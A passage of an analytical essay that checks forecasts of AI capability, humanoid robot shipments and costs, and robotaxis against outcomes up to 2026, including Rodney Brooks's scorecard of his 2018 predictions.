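The fastest forecasts extrapolate from METR's time horizons. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, seven doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 2,000 hours, a working year, in the second half of 2028. A horizon that long still would not show that a model could replace an office worker.

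Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Few of these forecasters would disagree, so that prediction is a weak test of whose method is better.

### Recent forecasts that can already be checked

Goldman Sachs expected 3,500 humanoid shipments in 2024 and 20,000 in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs* (2024). Counts for 2025 range from about 7,000 to 16,000, so the 2025 forecast was too high by a quarter or more, which isn't bad given that the market barely existed when the bank made the forecast.

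Morgan Stanley then made the opposite mistake. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the bank expected Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It raised the figure to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000. Counterpoint counted about 19,000 shipments in the first half alone from the five largest makers, all Chinese. Morgan Stanley excludes prototypes and robots that makers use themselves, but its first forecast was probably still too low.

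Bank of America seems to have been too optimistic about the same year. It expected 90,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, while Counterpoint counted a little over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome. Reaching 90,000 would take about 52,000 more in the fourth quarter, over three times the third quarter's number. Counterpoint's own forecast of 50,000 is only about 12,000 above the nine-month count and will probably turn out slightly low.

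Counterpoint did worse at predicting what work the robots would do. At the start of 2026 it expected factories, car plants and logistics to take about 72% of new humanoids in 2027, according to Astera's *2026 год станет этапом масштабирования рынка гуманоидных роботов*. To reach that level, the share that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 would have to quadruple. Some growth seems likely, since the Chinese maker UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S factory robots to 5,000. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, electronics and car supply chains in the first half of 2027.

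Banks have also underestimated how quickly humanoids would get cheaper. Goldman Sachs had expected their manufacturing cost to fall by 15 to 20% a year, but it fell by 40%. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a humanoid in rich countries at about $200,000 in 2024 and did not expect it to reach $50,000 until 2050. Chinese makers already sell full-size robots for around $50,000, although American buyers may not be able to import them.

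The cautious forecast for industrial robots was right for several years. Deloitte says it predicted slow growth in 2020, and annual sales then stayed at roughly 500,000 robots from 2021. Installations rose above 600,000 in 2025, so the flat period may be over. No industrial forecast needed as large a revision as Goldman Sachs made for humanoid robots, when it raised its forecast for the 2035 market from $6 billion to $38 billion within a year.

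### Driverless cars and earlier humanoids

In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In November 2026 it had just over 1,500 driverless vehicles registered in Texas. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, opened a regular service in San Francisco. GM suspended the service in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and disbanded Cruise a year later.

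The promise also changed. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" once meant a car that people would own and that needed no human help once it had a destination. It now usually means a taxi run by a company whose staff can advise the car remotely. These taxis are useful and have a good safety record, but they took longer to arrive than promised and aren't quite what the promoters described.

Musk's targets for Tesla's Optimus have followed a similar course so far. In January 2025 he said Tesla would probably make several thousand of the robots that year. Astera cites Counterpoint's estimates that 16,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 and that about 5% of them, or roughly 800, were Tesla's. Maliarenko reports that Tesla plans to sell a million by 2035. That is about 3% of the worldwide sales Bank of America expects by then, so either the bank's forecast is very optimistic or Tesla expects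 to be a minor supplier.

Humanoids have also had several false starts. Waseda University in Tokyo built one in the early 1970s. Honda presented ASIMO in 2000, and Sony developed a small humanoid called QRIO in 2003 but never sold it. The French company Aldebaran had some success with a small model, NAO, and less with a larger one, Pepper. Brooks says he used a slide in 1998 with much the same sales pitch that companies make today.

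Two of the more successful models, Brooks's Baxter and Sawyer, had no legs. A Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when its owner shut it down in late 2025, about 28 times as long as Figure's robot worked at BMW. The history is therefore stronger evidence against legged robots than against robots with humanlike arms.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks made a set of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has published his record on them every year since. He updated the predictions in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

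| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and 14 by late 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks rules it out for 2027 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops within an area | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote help |
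| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026 | No demonstration, according to Brooks |
| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task, according to Brooks |
| Dexterous hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, from 2023 |

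He concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many people had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. For example, he had expected governments to fund basic research on robots that care for the elderly, and they didn't.

His record is good, but his method makes it look better than it is. He mostly predicts that something will not happen before a certain year, and such a prediction is correct whether the thing happens much later or never. Only his predictions that something will happen by a certain year can show that he was too optimistic.

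The third prediction in the table also looks wrong on an ordinary reading, because Waymo's passengers already choose where to get in and out, years before 2032. Brooks leaves the prediction open because he meant cars that needed no human help at all. His definition fairly reflects what companies were promising in 2018, but passengers who reach the right address without a driver may not care whether the car had human help.

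### The mistakes each side repeats

People who expect rapid change often assume a product will spread as fast as the research behind it advances. Brooks cites a humanoid maker's chief executive who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, while Bank of America expects companies to have sold only about three million humanoids worldwide by then. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect humanoids to reach 10% of American households until 2050. Marcus predicted that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, and the shipment figures so far support him.

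Skeptics have repeatedly underestimated software. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Less than nine years later, METR estimated that a model could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Lee similarly underestimated software's ability to plan, and Holson underestimated robots' ability to learn household tasks.

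Skeptics can also be slow to notice progress in hardware. In January 2026 Brooks objected to the claims of many humanoid makers, partly because he said their robots had done no practical work. But by then humanoids had done a small amount of it. Digit had moved totes for a customer, and Figure's robot had loaded parts at BMW.

In his 2017 essay, Brooks quotes Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS. The first satellite went up in 1978, but the US military generally accepted the system only in the early 2000s, and by 2017 a watch could use it to record which side of the street Brooks ran on. Bank of America calls 2023 the turning point for humanoids. If they took as long as GPS did, counting from that year, they would become generally accepted in the mid-2040s. Morgan Stanley forecasts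 a similar timeline, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s and faster growth in the late 2030s and 2040s.
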